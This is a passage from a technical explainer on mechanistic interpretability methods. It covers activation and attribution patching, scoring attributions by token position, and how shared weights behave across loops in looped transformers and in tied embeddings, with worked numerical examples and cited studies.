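The bypass makes the same thing possible in a network. Suppose M = x and Y = M − x. Changing x changes M, and patching M changes Y, but Y is zero for every x because the direct route cancels the route through M. Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's conditions under which dependence does carry over. One sufficient set requires that the first variable can produce every value of the middle one, and that every path from the first variable to the last runs through the middle one. Single neurons and heads rarely meet the second requirement, although the entire residual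 stream after a layer might. In a looped network, too, an effect of one loop on the next does not guarantee an effect on the output.

This can make an explanation incomplete. An earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but no features that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph contained features that detect particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

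### When single scores can be added

Single noising scores add up to the joint effect exactly when the cross-interactions sum to zero. This always holds if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, as in Y = A + B. The same condition applies to two heads and to two uses of one head's weights at different token positions.

To check a pair, the researcher patches both components in one additional run. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but the number of groups soon becomes too great to test as their size increases.

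Whether components interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. In the running example, Y + 1 = (1 + A)·(1 + B), so a researcher who measured log(Y + 1) would find no interaction. Setting A to 0 would lower this measure by log 3, setting B to 0 would lower it by log 7, and setting both to 0 would lower it by log 21, which is the sum of the two separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found that switching between probabilities and logit differences can change which components appear important.

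Switching the components one after another also gives scores that add up to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines indirect effects this way because effects that each start from the same baseline do not generally sum to the total. Setting A to 0 before B gives effects of 14 for A and 6 for B, while the reverse order gives 2 for A and 18 for B. Both orders total 20, but A's share depends on the order, and nothing in the network determines which order is right.

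## Choosing between one use of a weight and all its uses

"This attention head matters" can be a claim about the head at one token position or about the head's weights, which the model uses at every position. In the running example, patching A or B to 0 removes one use of w and lowers the output by 14 or 18, while setting w itself to 0 removes both uses and lowers the output by 20.

Published studies differ in this choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies of circuits, the small parts of a network's graph that researchers hold responsible for a task. Three studies changed activations at all token positions and three only at specific ones. The seventh changed them at specific positions to find its circuit, then at all positions to evaluate it.

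Setting a head's output to zero at every position has the same effect on any given prompt as setting its output matrix to zero, because each head has its own output matrix. In a looped model, the output would also have to be set to zero at every pass. Patching in activations from another prompt is different, because there may be no setting of the weights that produces them.

### The gradient of a shared weight

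Training computes a single gradient for a shared weight, and this gradient is a sum over the weight's uses. To derive it, give the untied copy separate weights w_1 to w_K, one for each use, and write its output as Y(w_1, ..., w_K). The original network is the case where they all equal w. By the chain rule,

dY/dw = Σ_k (∂Y/∂w_k)·(dw_k/dw) = Σ_k ∂Y/∂w_k

because each dw_k/dw is 1. In the running example, with both weights at 2 and inputs of 1 and 3:

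Y = w_A·x1 + w_B·x2 + w_A·w_B·x1·x2

∂Y/∂w_A = x1 + w_B·x1·x2 = 1 + 6 = 7

∂Y/∂w_B = x2 + w_A·x1·x2 = 3 + 6 = 9

dY/dw = 7 + 9 = 16

Differentiating Y = 4w + 3w² directly also gives 16.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Multiplying it by the weight gives a quick estimate of the effect of removing the weight. Here the estimate is a loss of 2 × 16 = 32, but the true loss is 20.

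The estimates for the separate uses, 2 × 7 = 14 and 2 × 9 = 18, exactly match the effects of setting A or B alone to zero. The error comes entirely from adding them, which counts the interaction effect of 12 twice. The error can be larger when a weight has more uses. If a network applies w in K successive loops, so that the output is w^K·x, the gradient estimate is K times the true effect of setting w to zero.

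The effects of different uses can also cancel. Suppose the output were A − B and both inputs were 1. The gradients for the two uses would be 1 and −1, which add up to zero. This total is correct for the weight, because A and B are always equal and removing w doesn't change the output. But each use still has an effect on its own, since patching A alone from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 2.

### Attribution patching and its errors

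Gradients can also replace most of the runs that activation patching needs. Patching every component exactly takes one run per component and position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each of its about 2.6 million neurons once per position.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation is a in the clean run and a' in the corrupted run, and M is the output score, the estimated effect of patching it is

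(a' − a)·∂M/∂a

For A in the running example, with corrupted inputs of zero, this estimate is −2 × 7 = −14, which is exact, but estimates in real networks often aren't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, on two of three tasks they were better than an older method based on exact patching at recovering circuits that people had already found.

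Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. First, when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already attends almost entirely to one position, a small change to a key or query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch might redirect the head. Second, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel, so that a small error in either estimate is larger than the total effect.

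A more general repair came in June 2026. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

estimated effect = ∇M·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and ∇M and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to that activation. For example, if the output score were A² and a patch moved A from 2 to 0, the gradient term alone would give a change of −8. The second term adds 4, which gives the true change of −4.

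Zhang and Wang found that most of attribution patching's error arises downstream of the patched component, and that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly predicts it. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, their correction reduced the error for the five most important components from 18.1 to 12.0 percent of the range of true effects, and splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 3.0 percent. One head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it to 12th. The correction can overshoot when a patch is large. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, although five steps reduced it to 18.0 percent.

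These corrections fix the estimate for a component patched on its own. Zhang and Wang point out that patching several components together adds terms for each pair, but they do not measure these terms. In the running example, the error comes entirely from such terms. The output is linear in each of w_A and w_B separately, so neither estimate needs correcting, but their sum is still 32.

The same calculation does work if one treats w as a single variable. The second derivative of Y with respect to w is the sum of the second derivatives over all pairs of uses, here 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. The corrected loss is 32 − ½ × 6 × 2² = 20, which is exact because Y is quadratic in w.

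Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use less computation by patching only a small sample of components exactly and shifting the remaining estimates by the median error in the sample. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. They too estimate isolated effects, and they warn that accurate individual scores do not guarantee a circuit that works when researchers patch its parts together.

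### Scoring each position separately

Attribution patching can score an edge separately at each position, but automatic circuit discovery has usually summed these scores across positions and then kept or dropped the edge at all of them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

Summing an edge's scores across positions can distort its ranking in two ways. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another has a total of 1 and ranks below an edge that scores 2 at both. The sum can also overestimate an edge that has small scores at many positions. An edge that scores 2 at each of ten positions has a total of 20 and ranks above an edge that scores 10 at a single position and zero elsewhere.

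Haklay and colleagues measured cancellation and overestimation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their reference ranking added absolute scores over positions and prompts, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. They measured cancellation by comparing this ranking with one that added signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. They measured overestimation by comparing it with one that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt. As controls, they compared rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data, which shows how much rankings vary when only the data changes.

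| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the top edges therefore depends on how one combines effects across positions. Whether that is an error depends on what the ranking is for. If someone plans to remove an edge at every position, the signed total is the right first-order estimate, and many small effects may well outweigh one large effect. The totals are misleading if the circuit is meant to show where in the prompt the relevant computation happens.

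Haklay and colleagues' alternative scores every edge at every position. This requires edges between positions, because attention moves information from one token to another. A head at position t has three kinds of incoming attention edge: its own query, and the key and value at each position up to t. To score one of them, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Replace that single query, key or value with its corrupted value.
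2. Recompute the head's output at position t exactly, including the softmax that sets the attention proportions.
3. Multiply the change in this output by the gradient of the output score.

A greedy search then builds the circuit backwards from the final output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the part already built.

The first test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small matched the model about as well as position-agnostic ones, while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that advantage is built in, since a position-agnostic circuit has to include an edge at all positions or none. But the result does show that most of the extra edge uses in the position-agnostic circuits were unnecessary for the task.

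Every prompt in that dataset has the same layout. For other data, Haklay and colleagues introduce schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though the second is longer. The method adds up the edge scores within each span, averages them over prompts and builds one circuit over the spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, it converts the spans back into token positions.

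Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write and apply the schemas. It did better when it was also given a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. With the mask, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B tasks included a test of gender bias.

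A schema's spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse prompts that name Mary first separately from those that name John first. The method also adds signed scores within a span, so positive and negative ones can still cancel there, though on a smaller scale.

A later study suggests that cancellation is sometimes modest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, after which the model should output D. They found that circuits extracted with rare tokens had different edges from those extracted with common tokens, but performed the same computation. Their discovery method kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so it could have missed a difference in where the model uses an edge. To check, they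 recomputed the attribution scores separately for each position.

Adding up signed scores cancelled between 7 and 13 percent of the total absolute attribution, and 64 to 74 percent of the total lay at the position where the model makes its prediction. These figures are shares of attribution, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1 percent of top edges that changed in GPT-2 small. Edges that two circuits shared had nearly the same distribution of attribution over positions in both. Changing token frequency shifted only one to two percentage points more of the attribution than repeating the extraction with tokens of the same frequency, though the difference was statistically significant in all five models.

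This is evidence of a small difference in where the edges' estimated effects occur. It does not establish that the model processes rare and common tokens differently, because Makou and colleagues did not build position-specific circuits and test whether each worked on the other kind of token. They also could not separate the choice of edges from the choice of positions, since signed scores may cancel in one comparison but not the other.

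Researchers can also score weights by position. Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into simpler parts and tests which parts the network needs for a given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A method that scores each part using only the matrix's input vector may have to give a part the same score at both occurrences of "bank", although the later one probably matters more for "manager". The paper's method therefore scores importance separately at each position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also switches parts of a matrix on or off at each position, so a single forward pass applies different matrices to different tokens. This is in effect an edit to a copy of the network whose weights are not shared across positions.

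### One score for every node of a graph

Treating all uses of a weight together is attractive in graph neural networks. These networks reuse one message function across all connected nodes, and sometimes at every step, so a fully unrolled causal graph grows with the input. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapts attribution patching to these networks and keeps a single copy of each neuron in the causal graph, even though the neuron has a different activation at every node of the input.

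MINAR scores connections between individual neurons, and each connection corresponds to one weight. It computes an attribution score at every node, averages the scores over nodes and then over input graphs, and only then takes the absolute value. Scores with opposite signs can therefore cancel, as they can across token positions. He et al. note that another pooling method could replace the average.

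They tested MINAR on a network trained to find shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's distance from the source:

d_v ← min over neighbours u of (d_u + length of the edge from u to v)

The network had two layers, one for each of two such steps, and each layer used the same weights at every node. MINAR picked out a circuit of 10 connections from 18,240, the smallest number that theory allows. On its own, this circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,871.

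A second network also had to predict whether a node is reachable from the source. Its circuit, which had 11 connections, showed that the network used a shortcut instead of searching the graph separately. The network computed reachability as 2.6463 − 0.2927 × (its internal distance value), so any node with a distance value below about 9 counted as reachable. It still scored 100 percent on the reachability test, so the shortcut could not have been found from accuracy alone.

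The hardest test was a network that ran seven graph algorithms by applying one shared processor repeatedly, so its weights were shared across steps as well as nodes. Its test accuracy ranged from 36 percent on depth-first search to 98 percent on breadth-first search. The circuits for the Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford algorithms, which all use edge lengths, overlapped substantially.

He and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, which sums over every node and step. This score was the only method that failed to find the ten-connection circuit in the shortest-path network, but it often did better than attribution patching in the seven-algorithm network. A sum over uses can be good enough for finding which stored weights a task needs. Neither score identifies the node or step at which a weight has its effect.

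### Matching the unit to the question

The unit of attribution should be the set of uses of the weight that the conclusion is about, and the intervention should change all of them at once.

| Question | What to change | Loss in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Where in this prompt does the component have an effect? | Its output at one position | 14 or 18 |
| Does this prompt need the component at all? | Its output at every position together | 20 |
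| What would removing the weight do? | The stored weight, on many inputs | 20 for inputs 1 and 3, but 2 for inputs 1 and 0 |

One reason to prefer coarse units is that they keep the graph smaller. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks with circuits made of neurons, which have roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many nodes to choose from. Treating each token position separately multiplies the number again. For indirect object identification, Haklay and colleagues' position-aware graph has about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B. Nobody can read an explanation that detailed without grouping its parts.

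Coarse units also generalise more easily. A circuit defined by "position 7" cannot be applied to a prompt with five tokens. The shortest-path network was trained on graphs of up to six nodes, but its ten-connection circuit worked on graphs of up to 200 because it specified weights without specifying where the network would use them.

Pooling is safe only if the pooled uses are alike. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes averaging over prompts because it assumes that the model processes every example in the same way, and returns one circuit even if the model processes them differently. Averaging over positions carries the same risk. Coarse tests can also make a circuit look better than it is. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they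 kept only the connections in the circuit.

It makes sense to compute scores for each position first, because one can add them up later but cannot recover them from a total. A large gap between the signed and absolute totals is a sign of cancellation. If the conclusion concerns all the uses, an exact joint patch should then replace the sum.

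## Whether the same weights perform the same function

A looped transformer is a hard test of whether a weight performs a similar function each time the model uses it, because each loop starts from the output of the previous loop. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether all the loops in such a model perform the same function.

### One node for every loop

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) unrolled two looped language models, giving each application of a layer its own node. Ouro-2.6B runs all of its 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer applications. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers and two closing layers. Only the core loops, running 16 times in these experiments, which makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer applications. Wang and Reid warn that a standard tool for recording activations silently keeps only those from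 the last loop. Because a looped layer runs several times, an instruction to patch "layer 10" must also specify the loop.

The arrows differ between designs. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* defines a design in which attention reads keys and values only from the same loop. A token's state after loop 3 therefore depends on loop 2 at that token and on loop 3 at earlier tokens. Huginn also has an arrow from the encoded prompt to every loop, because it feeds the prompt in again each time.

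Ekbote and colleagues tested a different arrangement, the Parallel Loop Transformer. Each loop after the first receives the current token's embedding plus the previous loop's output for the preceding token. The loops at one token can run simultaneously because none uses another's output for that token. Whether the uses of a shared weight form a chain therefore depends on how the loops are connected.

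### Why scores add up differently in a chain

The smallest possible loop applies one weight twice:

h = w·x

Y = w·h = w·(w·x)

With w = 2 and x = 3, h is 6 and Y is 12. Setting the output of either use of w to zero reduces Y by 12, and so does setting both to zero. The scores for the two individual uses add up to 24, twice the true total.

Noising also overcounts in the running example, but there the cause is the product A·B. Here both uses lie on a single route to the output, so each score is the entire effect. Denoising distinguishes the two cases. If the corrupted input is 0, restoring either h to 6 or the output of the second use recovers all 12. In the running example, restoring A or B alone recovered much less than the total. In a chain of K loops, the scores from noising one use at a time add up to K times the true effect, just as the gradient estimate does.

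Transformer blocks usually add their output to a residual stream, so the incoming state can bypass a block. Removing a block's addition passes that state on unchanged, as if w were 1 at that use. In the example, skipping one use lowers Y by 6, and skipping both lowers it by 9, to 3.

| Change | First use only | Second use only | Both uses | Sum of single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the output to 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
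| Pass the input on unchanged | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

An earlier use of the weights also determines the input to a later one. If both uses double their input and the first receives 3, the first adds 3 and the second adds 6. In a network with nonlinear layers, a different input can change the kind of effect the weights have, as well as its size.

### Uneven progress through a graph

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) looks for such differences in a simple task. Each prompt lists the edges of a ten-node graph in which every node has exactly one successor, then gives a starting node. The model must name the node reached after eight steps. The models repeat a two-layer block either six or eight times. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the models could divide the eight steps among the loops in any way.

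Wu and colleagues followed the walk by applying the output layer after every loop and noting the most common prediction. They used graphs that form a single cycle, where the predicted node shows how far the walk has gone. Of twelve models with eight loops, five advanced one node per loop. Two others advanced two nodes per loop for four loops and then stayed at the answer. One of the six-loop models advanced two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3, then one in each of the last three. A few models jumped back and forth before they settled.

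These readings show only what the output layer can decode, so the block may still compute something in a loop that leaves the prediction unchanged. But a model that advances by two nodes in one loop and by one node in a later loop, using the same weights, doesn't follow a rule of one step per loop.

### Steering a frozen block

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the state entering a loop determines what the loop does. They took the six-loop model with uneven steps, ran it to its answer u, and trained a small map J to alter the state before one extra loop:

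h_7 = F(J(h_6))

F is the shared block, whose weights stay frozen, and h_6 is the state after six loops. J is linear apart from a constant term and acts on each token separately, so it cannot look up an edge of the graph by itself, since that requires moving information between tokens.

On graphs not used to train the model or the map, the extra loop predicted the successor of u in 48.2 percent of cases without J and in 99.6 percent with a map trained for one step. With a second map, trained for two steps, the same frozen block predicted the node two steps beyond u in 98.2 percent of cases.

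J might contribute the algorithm itself. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, while the other also learned to predict the next node after every loop. They then fitted the same kind of map to all ten models. One-step steering worked in 100 percent of cases for the models trained on every step and in 66.5 percent for the others. Two-step steering worked in 13.2 percent of cases for the models trained on every step and in 50.5 percent for the others. The map's success depends on what the block has learned, which favours the view that J selects among existing computations. A more flexible map might still succeed where this one failed.

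The control becomes less accurate with repetition. Applying the one-step map before two successive loops reached the right node in 93.6 percent of cases, but accuracy fell to 56.3 percent at the third loop. By the eighth, sequences that mixed the one-step and two-step maps were right only about 10 percent of the time. The order of the maps also mattered. Applying the one-step map and then the two-step map gave 65.3 percent accuracy, while the reverse order gave 74.5 percent, although both should end at the same node.

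### What attention patterns carry

The next experiments traced this control to attention. Researchers can patch a head's whole output or only its attention pattern, the proportions in which it draws on each position.

Suppose the walk in one run has reached node C, whose successor is D. In a second run, on a different graph, the walk has reached A, whose successor is B, and the successor of C is E. Copying the head's pattern from the first run into the second should make the head look up C in the second graph and return E, whereas copying its output should return D. Across three six-loop models, the pattern patch produced E in 77.8 percent of cases and the output patch produced D in 80.9 percent.

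The patterns also helped determine whether a model took one step or two. Inserting the second layer's patterns from a two-step run into a one-step run on the same graph raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. The reverse patch raised one-step answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. Wu and colleagues had picked these three models because their readouts showed both step sizes, so the averages do not describe looped models in general. The patches left a sizeable minority of answers unchanged or wrong, so other parts of the state must matter too.

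The test was repeated on Ouro-2.6B with a word puzzle. Ten sentences describe who passes a letter to whom, and the question is who holds it after a given number of steps. Ouro was fine-tuned on questions with one to four steps and then frozen, and a map was trained to steer it on questions with one to eight steps. On 256 eight-step questions, Ouro answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the steered attention patterns of sixteen heads in the fourth loop into an unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying the steered values instead gave none.

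When Wu and colleagues inserted the same heads' attention patterns from loop 2 into loop 4, this also failed, with a score of zero. The heads have the same weights in both loops, but what they attend to in loop 2 is of no use in loop 4.

### Fixed points and repeated stages

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), published five months earlier, found much more uniformity. The researchers ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on mathematical word problems. In three of them, including Huginn, the state after each layer soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. Each layer settled into a different state, so the model repeated the same cycle of states in every loop. The states of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

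Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern can change between loops by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so the patterns must settle once the states do. Over eight loops, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops, even in Ouro.

They also measured how widely attention spreads over the preceding tokens. In ordinary transformers, this spread changes in a characteristic way from the early layers to the late ones. In most of the looped models, every loop showed a sequence of changes similar to that in a comparable ordinary model. Layers thus seem to specialise in a stage of processing and repeat that stage in each loop.

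The stages may not stay the same when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Ouro's stages drifted when it ran for longer. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed only in ρ, which sets how strongly a state carries over to the next loop. At ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same up to 128 loops. At ρ = 1, they drifted, and predictions got worse once the model ran for more loops than in training.

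A fixed point makes uniformity easy to find. Take a loop that doubles its state up to a limit:

h_t = min(2·h_{t−1}, 12)

Starting from a state of 3, four loops give 6, 12, 12 and 12. Loops 1 and 2 double the state, and loops 3 and 4 leave it unchanged. Skipping any one loop doesn't change the final output, because the other three still reach 12. Setting the state to zero after any one loop reduces the final output from 12 to 0. Each test gives all four loops the same score, so neither shows that only two doublings were needed.

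In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that once a looped model reaches a fixed point, skipping loops does not change the output and every comparison between loops finds them alike, regardless of what the model did before that point. They trained 64 small looped models, whose performance on longer inputs ranged from complete failure to complete success. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. Neither this test nor measures of similarity between loops predicted which models would succeed.

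To study the earlier loops, Zhang and colleagues recorded when the answer at each token position stopped changing. In one task, the input is a sequence of permutations of four objects, and the model must output their combined effect so far at every position. The models solved the positions from left to right at a steady speed that depended on the number of loops used in training. Models trained with one loop per token advanced one position per loop, those trained with half as many loops advanced two, and those trained with a quarter as many advanced four.

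Zhang and colleagues confirmed the moving boundary with activation patching. They replaced the state at one position in one loop and let the remaining loops run. This never damaged earlier positions, and it damaged later positions only if they were not yet solved. Within a single loop, the same weights therefore compute new answers at some positions and preserve finished answers at others. A score for the whole loop, or one summed over positions, would mix these two functions.

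### Similar steps with different effects on the output

Wang and Reid asked whether a looped model is better described as one program run repeatedly or as a deeper network that happens to reuse its weights. They calculated the average derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one, a matrix that describes how small changes travel between two points in the unrolled network.

Whether a layer appeared to perform the same function in different loops depended on where the measured path ended. In Ouro, when paths ended at the final state, applications of the same layer in different loops were no more alike than applications of different layers. Their average similarity was 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs, where 1 means the same direction. When each path ended with its own loop, the similarity between matching layers rose to 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. In Huginn,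 matching paths were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9991.

The two-step chain shows why both results can hold. The derivative over a single step is w = 2 at either use. The derivative of the final output is w² = 4 with respect to x but 2 with respect to h, because a change in x passes through both uses. With matrices, the later steps also change the direction of the effect. Loops that share weights can therefore behave alike locally but still differ in how they affect the answer, which is what a patching score usually measures.

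### How the findings fit together

All of these results are consistent with the idea that a layer's behaviour follows from the state it receives. Blayney and colleagues found that attention was steady where states were steady, and Wu and colleagues changed the attention by changing the state.

The findings differ most clearly on Ouro. Blayney and colleagues found that its attention patterns were similar across loops, while Wu and colleagues found that patterns from loop 2 were useless in loop 4. Differences in measurement could explain this. Blayney and colleagues used a smaller Ouro model and averaged over all heads and many prompts. Wu and colleagues chose sixteen heads because they carried the answer to one kind of question. A head could spread its attention equally widely in both loops and still retrieve information from a different sentence in each. Average similarity is evidence that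 the stage of processing repeats, but it doesn't show that a particular head retrieves the same information.

Fixed points also weaken some of the evidence for uniformity. Huginn settles quickly, and Wang and Reid's figure of 0.9991 compares paths ending at loops 8 and 12. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues would predict near-identical derivatives there, so they provide little evidence about the first few loops. This objection is weaker for Ouro's repeated stages because Ouro never reaches a fixed point.

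Comparisons of model designs give only indirect evidence about whether shared weights perform the same function. The small corrections that Ekbote and colleagues added in each loop helped more as the number of loops grew, which suggests that loops benefit from somewhat different weights. *Loop the Loopies!* argues that when a 48-layer stack runs twice, its third layer works at depths 3 and 51, where the demands on it may differ. Repeating each layer immediately would avoid this. In a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion parameters, that order overtook whole-stack looping after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Ekbote and colleagues generally found whole-stack looping better for a given model size, but they trained on no more than 155 billion tokens. It remains unclear how much a layer's uses at distant depths interfere with each other.

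### A shared equation and a shared role

Two uses of the same weights share an equation if they compute the same function of their inputs, as the loops in a standard looped model do by design. They share a role if they also do the same thing in the runs being studied. In the example with a limit of 12, all four loops share an equation, but they have different roles because the first two double the value and the last two hold the result.

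Shared weights can also perform the same function each time they are used. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied looped models that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. One model keeps the current entity at a marker at the end of the prompt. In every loop, it attends to the next relation and applies it to that entity. When they replaced the state at the marker with one from another prompt, the model applied the next relation in the original prompt to the other prompt's entity. This worked even for steps beyond the longest chain in training.

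Whether two loops share a role depends on how one describes the role. "Apply the next relation" fits every loop of that model, but "read the relation at position 7" fits only one. The same distinction could explain why the patch from loop 2 to loop 4 failed in Ouro. If each loop looked up a later part of the chain, the attention patterns would not be interchangeable even though every loop performed the same kind of step. The failed patch therefore rules out a shared target of attention, but not a shared procedure. Anyone who maps loops to the steps of an algorithm has to specify whether a shared role means a shared target or a shared procedure.

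In the other model that Liang and colleagues studied, an entity's role can change while the entity remains decodable. The model stores each intermediate entity at the position of the corresponding relation. It can use a newly computed entity for the next step, but after further loops it no longer can. A simple readout still identified the second entity in 96.9 percent of cases after those loops, yet the model's score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting the vector from a newly computed state lowered the score to 0.031. The same weights received the same entity in both conditions but used it in only one, so a probe that finds the entity in two loops doesn't establish that both loops can use it.

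### Carrying a finding from one loop to another

Loops that share an equation produce the same output if they receive exactly the same complete input. In the example with a limit of 12, setting the input of loop 4 to 3 makes it return 6, just as loop 1 did. For a transformer, the complete input includes the states at every position the block can attend to and, in Huginn, the encoded prompt. Patching only one head or position leaves the rest of the receiving loop's state unchanged, so its output may still differ from the source loop's.

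Findings therefore transfer best when they describe what the block does in a given kind of state. The finding that a head copies the next relation when the current entity is fresh could hold in any loop that meets this condition, while the finding that the head matters in loop 2 applies only to that loop. In a successful example of the more general kind, Liang and colleagues placed the fresh state of the second entity at position 12, beyond the training range. The model then gave the result of applying the relation at position 13 a peak probability of 0.336, while the entity that had originally come next reached only 0.037.

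Before assuming that a patching result from one loop holds in another, a researcher should repeat the patch in the second loop. Comparisons should also include loops from before the state settles, because loops after that point are guaranteed to agree.

The effect of an intervention in one loop may not last through the next. Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept in Ouro, such as a country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing it throughout loops 2 to 4 succeeded in 38 percent of trials, but replacing it in loop 2 alone succeeded in only 21 percent. In the failed trials, the new answer first rose to a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens. Later loops then rebuilt the original concept from the rest of the state, and by the last loop the new answer had fallen to 44 and the original answer had returned to first place.

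The same rebuilding can make a component look unimportant. Removing the direction for one concept in loop 2 left all 42 of Ouro's correct answers unchanged, but removing it in loops 2 to 4 left 71 percent of them correct. Removing ten directions in loop 2 alone left 6 of the 42 correct. A score of zero for one direction in one loop is therefore weak evidence that the direction is unimportant, because later loops may restore what the patch removed.

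## What happens when a shared weight is changed

Changing a shared weight changes every use of it at once. In the running example, raising w from 2 to 3 adds 19 to Y. The change in A alone would add 7 and the change in B alone would add 9, so the remaining 3 appears only when both rise. Unlike a patch, the change to the weight also affects every later run.

### One table with two roles

Tied embeddings are a clear example because the model uses the same table for different purposes at the input and the output, and a vector that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

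Lopardo and colleagues investigated whether the input or output role shapes the tied table more. They compared OLMo-1B's tied table with the separate input and output matrices of a later, untied version. For each comparison, they fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors and averaged it across tokens. The tied table had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix.

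A method called the tuned lens also revealed a mismatch in the early layers. It trains a simple map at each layer to predict the model's final output from the state at that layer, then measures how far the prediction is from the real output. At the input layer, the two differed by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one.

Although the table is suited to output, it produces early states that are harder to translate into outputs. This is probably because a token's output vector has to match the contexts that come before the token, while a prediction made just after reading the token depends on what tends to come next.

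### Why the output role dominates

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived the training updates for both roles. Let h be the final state and p_k the probability that the model gives to word k. The gradient of the loss for row k in its output role is

(p_k − 1)·h if k is the correct next word

p_k·h otherwise

When input and output embeddings are tied, each prediction updates every row of the shared matrix through its output role, but only the current word's row through its input role. The row's total update is the sum of the two. Rare words are seldom the current word, so their rows are updated far more often through the output role than through the input role.

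Lopardo and colleagues measured how much the input and output roles each contributed to the gradient while training a tied OLMo-1B from scratch. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output role supplied about 70 percent of the total gradient norm. In the untied model, where each matrix receives only its own gradients, the output matrix also changed faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the output vectors had an average similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors.

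Rare words alone do not explain this difference. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) divided the vocabulary of an untied Pythia model into ten groups by frequency and found that the output matrix moved about 3.2 times as far as the input matrix in every group.

### How strong the causal evidence is

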